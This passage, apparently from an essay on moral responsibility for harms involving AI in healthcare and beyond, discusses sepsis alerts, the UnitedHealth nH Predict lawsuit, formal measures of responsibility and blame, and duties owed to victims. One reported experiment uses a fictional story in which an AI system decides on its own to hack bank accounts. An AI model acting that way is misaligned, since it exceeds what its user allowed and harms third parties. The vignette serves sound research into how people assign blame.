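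Even these results may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted sepsis only where doctors eventually ordered tests and antibiotics, which leaves out any cases that everyone missed. They also excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site because those patients developed sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, when the model is unreliable. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

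By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Four years after the Michigan results, a hospital that kept the old version needed a good reason, and it had little basis for blaming nurses who distrusted the alerts.

A hospital can test a model before anybody has to act on it. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version for over five months at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. At one threshold, it caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases but also flagged 19 per cent of patients without sepsis, so about one flagged patient in nine had sepsis. The results varied considerably with the definition of sepsis. A nurse who knows these figures can better judge how quickly to respond to an alert than one who knows only that "the AI detects sepsis".

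### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator protects the system, and with it the people who built and bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a mistake, but designers had not given them the display they needed, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

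Safety rules can create a moral crumple zone in advance. Elish points out that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot cannot regain control in that time, only the pilot counts as having failed. A manual that tells clinicians to confirm every result has the same effect if nobody gives them the time to do so.

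The concept is a reason to compare how much blame a person gets with how much control they had. It does not show that operators are innocent, and they could misuse it as an excuse.

### Two tests and four questions

Philosophers have tried to say what sort of control is enough. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, and *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) develops them for AI in general.

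The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. The clinic's booking software fails this test because the lump in the bus driver's breast, a strong reason to see her that day, made no difference to the instruction on the screen. The first sepsis model also did badly because it responded partly to what doctors had ordered, not only to the patient's condition.

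The second condition, tracing, resembles the design rule that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggested. The system's behaviour and effects must lead back to at least one designer or user who properly understands the system in both technical and moral terms.

Tracing is too easy to satisfy if one person anywhere is enough. An engineer at the supplier might fully understand a sepsis model while the nurse who answers its alerts doesn't know how often it is wrong. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Critics say meaningful human control is ill defined, but four questions make it easier to apply to a clinician.

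| What the operator needs | Question | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could she examine the case before she had to act? | The deployer, through staffing and the threshold |
| Information | Did she know how often the system errs, and could she see evidence it lacked? | The developer, by reporting error rates; the deployer, by passing them on |
| Authority | Could she depart from the output without being punished? | The deployer |
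| Training | Did she know where the system fails, and could she still do the task without it? | The developer and the deployer |

An operator who had all four is fully answerable for how she used the output, and is to blame if she used it carelessly. The radiologist in the tumour case seems to have had the time and authority to recommend a biopsy. The clinic receptionist was following an on-screen instruction while two patients waited in front of her, and she probably lacked most of the four.

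Lacking one of them does not always excuse the user. A doctor who knows she has not been trained on a system can ask for help or decline to use it, and if she uses it anyway, she is to blame for taking that risk. Managers who assign one nurse to answer 200 alerts a night also cannot escape blame by recording that a human reviewed each one.

### Who decided at UnitedHealth?

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth is largely about whether its staff or its software made coverage decisions. The software, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for people with Medicare Advantage, private insurance that provides Medicare benefits.

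Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate sued in November 2023.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage. They also allege that about 90 per cent of patients who appealed won, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. These figures do not support the "90 per cent error rate" cited in news reports and social media posts. Of 100,000 patients who were refused, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal,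 but some of them may be too ill to try.

Potter also writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the software's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, an employee who saw that somebody needed another week had formal authority but could not use it to allow the extra time without risking discipline. Applying the target to an average across many patients would have left more room for judgment.

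UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and patients plan care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not refuse it, and that any case that might end in a refusal goes to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually.

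No court has decided which account is true. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, under which clinical staff and physicians were to make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents, but not the source code. The documents cover how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the people who recommend coverage.

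That order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious but does not show that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time and could have been stricter even without the software. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

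The staff records are probably more useful than the source code for judging individual employees. If they show that managers punished people for departing from the forecast, those managers deserve most of the blame. The Medicare pilot in Texas suggests that human review can change many outcomes when reviewers are free to disagree. But a doctor who signed a refusal without reading the file would still be to blame, whatever her targets, because by signing she told the patient that a doctor had considered the case.

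### What jurors make of it

Ordinary people's judgments of clinicians also depend on what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a hypothetical radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing an abnormality. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had caught the abnormality. Bernstein warned that a radiologist who misses an abnormality the AI caught could be worse off than one who misses it without using AI.

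The mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had missed the abnormality too, according to Penn State Health News. Telling them how often the AI made errors also made them more lenient.

Jurors are right to take an AI system's warning into account, since it gives the radiologist more reason to look again. But how much it should count depends on how often the system is wrong, so a jury needs to know the error rate. If only five of every 100 scans the system flags show a real abnormality, a competent radiologist will dismiss most of its warnings and may eventually dismiss a correct one. Agreement with the AI is a weaker defence than it looks. If both missed an abnormality independently, that suggests it was hard to see, but if the radiologist simply accepted the system's answer, her miss adds no evidence of that.

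A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's own conduct matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion after examining a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for the one who looked twice.

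The difference is reasonable up to a point, because a second look is evidence of care. It would be less reasonable if hospitals introduced a second look mainly to impress juries and gave radiologists no extra time for it. These experiments used short written cases, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

If real juries behave the same way, a radiologist has a legal incentive to follow the AI whenever it flags something. She risks little by ordering an unnecessary scan and a great deal by overruling a correct alert. This would discourage her from using the independent judgment the hospital pays her for.

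### Sharing responsibility by agreement

Lang and colleagues want to relieve clinicians of some of this burden. They argue that errors by a "black box" system, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, can create responsibility gaps. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on the missing responsibility, which they divide into four parts.

| Part | What it involves | Who should take it on |
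|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Working out where the system will err and preventing harm | The developer |
| Explanatory | Explaining to the patient how the system reached its result | Clinicians and the hospital |
| Retrospective | Answering for harm already done | Clinicians and the hospital |
| Corrective | Preventing the same error from happening again | The developer |

The radiologist, for example, might tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this gave false reassurance, and that he is sorry he failed in his responsibility as a doctor. The hospital might help with the financial losses, and the developer would study the error and improve the system.

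The argument for doing this is that everyone involved chose to use a system they could not fully understand. Lang and colleagues accept that this choice may have been right, since refusing to use a more accurate system would also harm patients. But people who accepted the risk would be wrong to refuse responsibility for the results, even though nobody could blame them for an unforeseeable error.

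An obvious objection is that this traps the radiologist, who ought to defer to the more accurate system but then has to answer for its mistakes. Lang and colleagues reply that people sometimes end up in such positions and that sharing the burden makes it lighter. This reply is fair if he only has to explain and apologise, but much less convincing if he could also lose his licence.

The proposal also makes some duties sound more optional than they are. The radiologist may be unable to explain why the system classified the tumour as benign, but he can explain why he relied on it and why he did not recommend a biopsy. He owes the patient that explanation whether or not he chooses to give it.

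Unequal bargaining power is a more serious difficulty. Lang and colleagues rely on people's willingness to accept responsibility, but hospitals and suppliers settle much of this by contract. A hospital that keeps all its records in one company's software can't easily reject that company's terms, and a nurse has even less power to renegotiate hers. If responsibility goes to whoever agrees to accept it, the weakest party may end up with most of it and become a moral crumple zone by consent. Even the division that Lang and colleagues recommend favours developers, because clinicians would apologise and the hospital would pay, while developers would improve their product.

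Agreements are still useful, because a hospital and a supplier that settle in advance who will test the system, monitor its errors and talk to patients are less likely to leave these jobs undone. A large hospital group may also be able to insist on fair terms. Lawmakers could protect everyone else by setting minimum duties that no contract can shift. For instance, they could require suppliers to disclose error rates and forbid clauses that make clinicians pay for defects they could not have detected.

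## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

If a hospital and its supplier never agreed who would test a system and watch for its errors, other people have to determine each one's responsibilities after a patient is harmed. The classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths.

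According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes of the overdoses included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability and a failure to follow up accident reports properly. One operator testified that the machine gave many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety. She tended to ignore them, so she did not notice when the machine was about to overdose somebody. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, because each failure might not have killed anyone without the others.

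In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many contributors the "problem of many hands". He observed that some people unfairly escape blame in such cases while others unfairly take it, as *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports. Investigators may be unable to find out who did what. Even with a complete record, they may find that each contribution was too small or too excusable to justify much blame.

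People may be to blame for an accident even when it is hard to blame any one person. Whatever the programmers had done, the people who received the first accident reports could have investigated them properly, and later patients might then have escaped harm.

The problem of many hands is one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, and the other three make it harder to overcome. If everyone accepts bugs as inevitable, nobody asks who should have found a particular bug. If staff use the computer as a scapegoat, they stop looking for the people behind it. And if a company owns its software but disclaims liability for it, the company has less reason to look for faults, even though it is best placed to find them.

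Ryan and colleagues reject the excuse that all software has bugs when a system is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure people or damage the environment. Engineers cannot remove every bug from such a system, but standard practice is to reduce the number and keep evidence of the work. A manufacturer without that evidence has a poor excuse.

### Does AI change the problem?

The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is an older problem under a new name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

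1. The gap arises because nobody seems to have had enough control over what the AI system did.
2. The system is either a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent at all.
3. If it can bear responsibility, the question is how a group can be responsible as a whole, which philosophers already ask about companies.
4. If it cannot, the responsibility lies with the people who contributed, and the difficulty is the problem of many hands.

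A system with a fixed task bears no responsibility, so on this argument the clinic's booking software raises only the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many contributors. That seems right, because the hard questions about the bus driver's wait are about the people who shaped the task.

But a responsibility gap could also arise when only one person is involved. Suppose an inventor builds a learning robot alone, tests it carefully and uses it in her own garden, where it injures a visitor in a way nobody could have foreseen. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have foreseen, and having twenty colleagues would not change that. The argument therefore does not resolve every responsibility gap, though it covers most commercial AI, which many people build and use.

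Llorca Albareda accepts that AI adds to the older problem. *Uncovering the gap* mentions the large databases behind these systems, the criteria that developers use in training, and the large number of systems in use. The databases add more contributors. A receptionist who recorded missed appointments five years ago contributed to the software's estimates without knowing that anyone would build it.

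Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. Abundance describes many cases better than a gap does. If three people each skipped a check that would have saved a patient, all three can be held responsible, and the remaining question is how much responsibility each bears.

### Counting the other changes

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern propose a numerical measure of each person's responsibility for an outcome. Under a simple test of causation, a person's act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when more people contribute than the outcome requires. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so the test implies that no voter caused the victory.

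Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other things would have had to be different before this one act decided the outcome. If *k* is the smallest number of such changes, the degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1).

Anyone whose act was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one person's vote became decisive. Each of the eleven therefore scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have scored 1.

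Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose for a child. The developer, the hospital and the nurse were each supposed to check such doses, and any one check would have caught the mistake, but all three skipped theirs. In a second hospital, the developer used a wrong formula, the hospital entered a wrong setting and the nurse mistyped the child's weight. Each error was enough on its own to cause the overdose, and nobody skipped a check that would have helped.

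| | Three skipped checks | Three sufficient faults |
|---|---|---|
| What would have saved the child | Any one party doing its job | All three doing their jobs |
| Other changes needed before one party's act was decisive (*k*) | 0 | 2 |
| Each party's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sum of the three | 3 | 1 |

The total of the scores varies from case to case. It is 3 in the first hospital, 1 in the second and 11/6 in the 11–0 election, and it can be less than 1. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. In one version of the model, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had not.

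For the skipped checks, the result matches ordinary moral thinking. The developer could have saved the child, and the fact that the hospital and the nurse could have done so too does not reduce its responsibility. The result for the three sufficient faults is less convincing. The nurse's mistake would have harmed the child by itself, and it is hard to see why similar mistakes by two other parties would make her any less careless.

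Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this kind of difficulty. They cite a legal principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which tracks how close an act came to deciding the outcome rather than how bad the act was.

Some people would prefer shares that add up to a fixed total. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe how Halpern and Meir Friedenberg later divided a group's blame using the Shapley value. This method from game theory calculates how much each party adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Within each hospital, the three parties are in identical positions, so each would get a third of the blame. The total is tidier,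 but the shares don't show that in the first hospital any one of the parties could have saved the child.

### Who counts as one party?

The score also depends on how the case is described. Chockler and Halpern show that treating the other ten voters in the 11–0 election as a single variable raises the remaining voter's score from 1/6 to 1/2, because only one other variable then has to change.

The same thing can happen with companies. Suppose that in the second hospital the developer was responsible for both the wrong setting and the wrong formula. The nurse typed the same wrong number however an assessor counts, but her score is 1/3 if the assessor counts three faults and 1/2 if the assessor counts two parties, the developer and the nurse.

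Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better, which lawyers already argue about. But the parties to a dispute have a stake in which model is chosen. When several faults were each sufficient, a company can lower its responsibility score by presenting its work as the work of five separate teams. An assessor should therefore decide who counts as one party before calculating any scores, based on who could direct and correct the work.

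Unequal contributions also make responsibility harder to divide. In a variant of one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another leaves 100, and either load would have made it collapse. The basic formula gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would give 9/10 and 1/10. This works for rubbish because the loads can be weighed, but nobody has a common measure for comparing poor training data with a skipped test.

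### Blame and what each party believed

These scores don't account for what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear given its beliefs before it acted. This is the average of the party's degrees of responsibility across the situations it considered possible, weighted by the probability it gave each situation.

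In the hospital with the skipped checks, suppose the developer knew that the software might recommend this dose and that the hospital would not check it. But it was 90 per cent sure that the nurse would. If she checks, no harm follows and the developer's responsibility is 0. If she does not, the developer's own omission is decisive and its responsibility is 1. Its degree of blame is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

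After the overdose, its degree of responsibility is still 1.

Suppose each of the three parties is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will check, and treats their decisions as independent. Each then puts the chance that both others will skip the check at 1 per cent, so each has a degree of blame of only 0.01. Yet if all three skip the check for this reason, the overdose goes through.

Something similar happened in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian but did not challenge the *Vincennes*, because their captains thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains had good reason to object and little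 to lose by doing so, although trusting better equipment is usually sensible.

A low degree of blame counts as a defence only if the belief behind it was reasonable. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known, since the danger was well documented, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had.

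The formula can be applied to either set of beliefs, so it cannot settle the dispute between the strict view of the knowledge condition and the "should have known" view. But the choice between them can greatly change the result. Suppose a short trial would have revealed that nurses on a busy ward check only four doses in ten. Using that reasonable belief instead of the developer's actual one raises the developer's degree of blame sixfold, to 0.6.

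A developer's marketing can also make it unreasonable for the developer to believe that users will catch its software's mistakes. If the developer tells hospitals that the software rarely makes mistakes, it gives nurses a reason not to check the output, so it cannot fairly count on their checks as a safeguard.

A figure such as 0.1 also sounds small because it describes a single patient. If the software recommends 1,000 dangerous doses and nurses catch 90 per cent of them, 100 children still receive an overdose. A developer that is 90 per cent sure each nurse will catch the error should expect about that many overdoses, and few people would call such a developer nearly blameless.

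Another problem is that Chockler and Halpern's definitions of responsibility and blame leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this and say that moral judgment needs both. In one of their examples, a firing squad of ten marksmen kills a prisoner. Only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Yet all ten meant to take part in the killing, so if the execution was unjust, it would be odd to say that each did only a tenth of a wrong.

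### When the software only raised a risk

It is often uncertain whether the software made any difference to a particular person. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer who sprays his corn with an insecticide that raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and the neighbour catches one. Out of every 30 such colds, 20 would have happened anyway, so there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference. Chockler and Halpern put the farmer's degree of blame for the cold at 1/3.

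This calculation uses what people know after the event, whereas the developer's 0.1 came from what it believed beforehand. Suppose the cancer would have spread in 20 of every 100 women in the bus driver's position even with a prompt examination, and in 30 of every 100 after a seven-week wait. The clinic's degree of blame for the spread would then be 1/3.

The figure applies only to the link between the wait and the spread of the cancer. It does not reduce the clinic's fault in making her wait, which would have been just as serious if the lump had been harmless.

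### Errors a doctor could have caught

In many workplaces, software decides the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a person. Qi and colleagues propose a way to assign responsibility for the errors that result. They compare each error with what would have happened if the person had decided every case. An error is avoidable if the person would have got the case right, and inevitable if not. They also consider whether the AI flagged the case for the person to decide.

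The test of the framework used a public collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, some from patients with pneumonia. A fairly weak model served as the AI, and a stronger model stood in for the doctor. The AI decided a case by itself if its estimated probability of pneumonia was above an upper limit or below a lower one, and flagged every case in between.

| Type of error | Errors in the test | Who is responsible, according to Qi and colleagues |
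|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable and not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable and flagged | 2 | The person who decided |

The person is responsible for only two of the 158 errors. The software cannot bear responsibility, so responsibility for its errors passes to the people who trained it and chose to use it. The two limits are thresholds, so whoever sets them is a designer, even if that is a hospital manager who narrowed the band between them to save doctors' time.

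Responsibility for the 83 errors in the middle row is the most disputable. If the AI had flagged those X-rays, the doctor would have misread them. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the failure to flag could score 1 for each avoidable error but only 1/2 for each of these, because preventing the error would also have required the doctor to read the X-ray correctly. Qi and colleagues treat both groups alike, arguing that an AI system should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error. This standard is sensible for designing a system, but it holds the designer responsible for falling short of it even when this made no difference to the patient.

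The test cannot show how real doctors would perform, since a second model played the doctor. A real doctor who sees the AI's answer may also accept it and make a mistake she would not have made alone. The framework assigns this avoidable error to the AI and the designer of the flagging on the grounds that the AI should have flagged the case for help, but in this case it did. Judging the doctor still requires knowing whether she had the time, information, authority and training to disagree.

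Qi and colleagues also score the decision to use the AI at all. They measure how much worse the combined system performs than the person alone, then reduce that figure if the system makes decisions more cheaply. In the X-ray test, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms fell from 0.896 for the person alone to 0.831 for the combined system. The discount is reasonable if the savings pay for treating more patients, but much harder to defend if the hospital keeps the money and the patients bear the extra errors.

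### Drawing the responsibilities in advance

Ryan and colleagues diagram who is responsible for what, to try to address the problem of many hands before anyone is harmed. Each link in the diagram has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, action or omission. A label on the link gives the sense of responsibility, which may be role, causal, legal or moral. The diagram also shows resources, such as training data, and who uses them.

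A team of engineers, clinicians, lawyers and safety experts then goes through the diagram with a list of guidewords, including "missing", "insufficient", "late", "duplicated", "misassigned" and "overloaded". For each task, they ask what would happen if the guideword applied, for example if nobody had the task or the person who had it already had too many others.

Ryan and colleagues applied the method to a system they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The system predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and may disregard it.

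One path through the diagram starts with the clinic staff who, over many years, typed in the patient records that became the training data. Applying the word "insufficient" to these records shows that some kinds of patient may be missing, so the predictions for such patients may be poor and a doctor may choose the wrong treatment. The team therefore gave the developer the extra task of assessing the data and compensating for gaps where possible. If the developer neglects this task, the diagram shows the developer as morally responsible for inadequate training, though people would probably still hold the doctor accountable for the wrong decision.

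Problems could also come from software tools that outside suppliers wrote, often without safety-critical uses in mind. A bug in one of them could survive into the finished system and affect its predictions. The exercise showed that the team needed to assign someone to check these tools.

The exercise also showed that the team's own remedies may overload the doctor. To guard against wrong predictions, the doctor was to talk to the patient, study the system's explanation, follow the patient's progress and rely on clinical expertise. Each precaution is sensible, but together they lengthen the consultation. The explanation might not help much, because some factors could influence the prediction about equally whether the risk is high or low. Ryan and colleagues worry that the doctor will become a "liability sink", which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

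The method can also help after an accident, because the diagram shows a company's failures alongside an individual's. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost the record of her path each time, so its warning came late. The safety driver was distracted. Uber had done too little to monitor drivers' attention, had analysed the risks inadequately and had deactivated an automatic braking system. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with the victim's family, so no court decided whether it was civilly liable.

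Ryan and colleagues admit that they have no strict criteria for when a link should count as moral responsibility. They also cannot easily test whether the diagrams predict real problems, because that would mean waiting for an accident. But a diagram, unlike a score, can show beforehand where responsibilities overlap. If the developer, the hospital and the nurse had drawn one, they would have seen three lines leading to the same dose check. On seeing the word "duplicated", they might have asked who would actually do it.

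### How people distribute blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) investigated how ordinary people assign blame for a harm, which they do without calculating 1/(*k* + 1). British and American participants recruited online read a fictional story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

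Carro and Lagnado ran an experiment comparing three versions of the story. In the first, a user tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI itself decides to hack the bank. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal, after the user mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. Each participant read one version. They recruited 159 people, although the group sizes they report (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162.

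A later experiment added the developer to the first two versions. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the user set only the goal, the developer had not done enough testing, and the user went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the answers of 159, 81 in the first group and 78 in the second.

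| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User set goal and means | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in the story |
| User set only the goal | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in the story |
| AI set goal and means | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in the story |
| User set goal and means, developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User set only the goal, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

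Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means, but whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. The story in which the user orders the hacking also calls him "malicious", so the first comparison does not isolate the effect of who chose the means. Part of the difference in blame may come from that word, and part from his asking for a crime.

The ratings for the developer are relevant to the dispute about knowledge. Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm than the one who had tested too little (80.8 versus 61.7). Yet they blamed the two about equally, and the difference was not statistically significant. They apparently did not accept that a company is less to blame because it tested too little. But the two stories also differed in other ways, including what the user did.

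Adding the developer also lowered the user's blame when he set only the goal. It fell from 49.7 to 36.4, although the new story added that he had left the AI unsupervised. The drop was only just statistically significant, and the AI's blame did not change significantly. In another experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same request, but his blame was 28.2.

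Dividing the AI in two gave participants no new information about what the user did, knew or intended, so it cannot make him less blameworthy. Yet participants blamed him differently. Their ratings are therefore evidence of how people assign blame, not of who deserves it. Likewise, the high ratings for the AI show only that people are willing to blame a machine.

Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory, not as a guide to how people should judge. But they also say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI chose the means. This does not follow, because a gap in Da Silva's sense is a mismatch between theory and intuition, and the ratings measure only the intuitions. People may strongly want to blame someone even when nobody meets the conditions for blame.

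The experiments are still useful to anyone who has to judge a real case. The participants read short stories about one imaginary crime, but jurors, managers and journalists may well react in similar ways. Someone who finds a user less blameworthy after hearing about the developer can check whether they have learned anything new about the user, such as that the developer told the user the system was safe to leave alone. If they have learned only that the developer also behaved badly, their judgment of the user should be the same as before.

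## What each party owes afterwards: answers, compensation and repair

Suppose an inquiry into the bus driver's case concludes that the clinic's managers were careless to double-book urgent appointments, that the software company should have warned them, and that the receptionist did nothing wrong. The driver is still ill, and nobody has told her why she waited. What she is owed depends partly on who was to blame, but the duties to give answers, compensation and repair each rest on a different fact, so they can fall on different people.

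| Duty | What gives rise to it | Who owes it here |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Having made or carried out a decision that affected her | The managers for the rule, the company for the estimate, the receptionist for what happened at the desk |
| Apologise | Having wronged her, or having been closely involved in the harm | The managers above all |
| Compensate | Having caused a loss that she should not have to bear | The clinic and the company, as organisations |
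| Correct or withdraw the system | Having the power to change it | The clinic for its own settings, the company for every other customer |

Correction is most urgent, because the software may send another patient home tomorrow. The clinic can exempt urgent appointments the same day. If the clinic cannot tell which other patients the software has delayed, it should switch off the double-booking until it finds out.

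An explanation has to cover the managers' decision as well as the software's calculation. Telling the bus driver that "the software estimated 45 per cent" explains what the screen showed, but not why the managers let attendance records determine who would see a doctor. An apology also has to name the wrong, which "We regret any inconvenience" does not do.

### Duties without fault

The inquiry may find that everyone took reasonable care. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that even blameless designers and users of a harmful system have duties to its victims.

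The argument starts with an ordinary family dinner, where a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what it is to be a parent. In a darker example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. The driver is not at fault, but something would be wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander did.

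Goetze describes a person as morally entangled with someone or something else when it is unclear where the person's own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Software developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goal and decide when training is finished, so their intentions shape what the system does later. Their profession also matters, because they are usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct it.

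Goetze considers an autonomous drone that kills a child. The engineers, soldiers and politicians involved may all have good excuses, but Goetze argues that they still ought to apologise, explain what happened and, if they can, offer compensation to the family or community. The engineers should also adjust the system and review how they build such systems, or perhaps give up their military contracts and campaign against the weapons.

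Philosophers disagree about when these duties begin. David Enoch holds that the lorry driver at first has only one duty, to take on further duties, such as visiting the injured child to apologise. Goetze (2021) replies in *Moral Entanglement* that in many cases the person has the further duties from the start. If the driver never visits, people fault him for not visiting, rather than for failing to adopt a duty to visit. On Goetze's view, the bus driver could ask the clinic for an explanation without first persuading it to accept that it owes her one.

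### Does this blame the innocent?

Goetze distinguishes three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, taking on obligations, and fulfilling obligations one already has. This distinction offers a reply to critics who might say that a duty to apologise and pay is a form of blame. For example, if a teenager commits an armed robbery, her father would be mistaken to accept fault if he brought her up well and knew nothing about it. He can still help her victims with their medical bills without implying that he was at fault.

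This answers the charge for explanations and repairs, and also for apologies if they are accurate. The receptionist can truthfully say "I am sorry that I sent you away that morning", but not "I am sorry that I treated you carelessly".

A duty to pay compensation is harder to justify when nobody is at fault. An engineer who had to pay for a stranger's cancer treatment would take little comfort from not being blamed. Duties without fault therefore need a limit, as Goetze recognises. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people demanded that Muslims in general answer for the violence of a few extremists. Goetze calls such demands overreach but does not work out where the limit lies.

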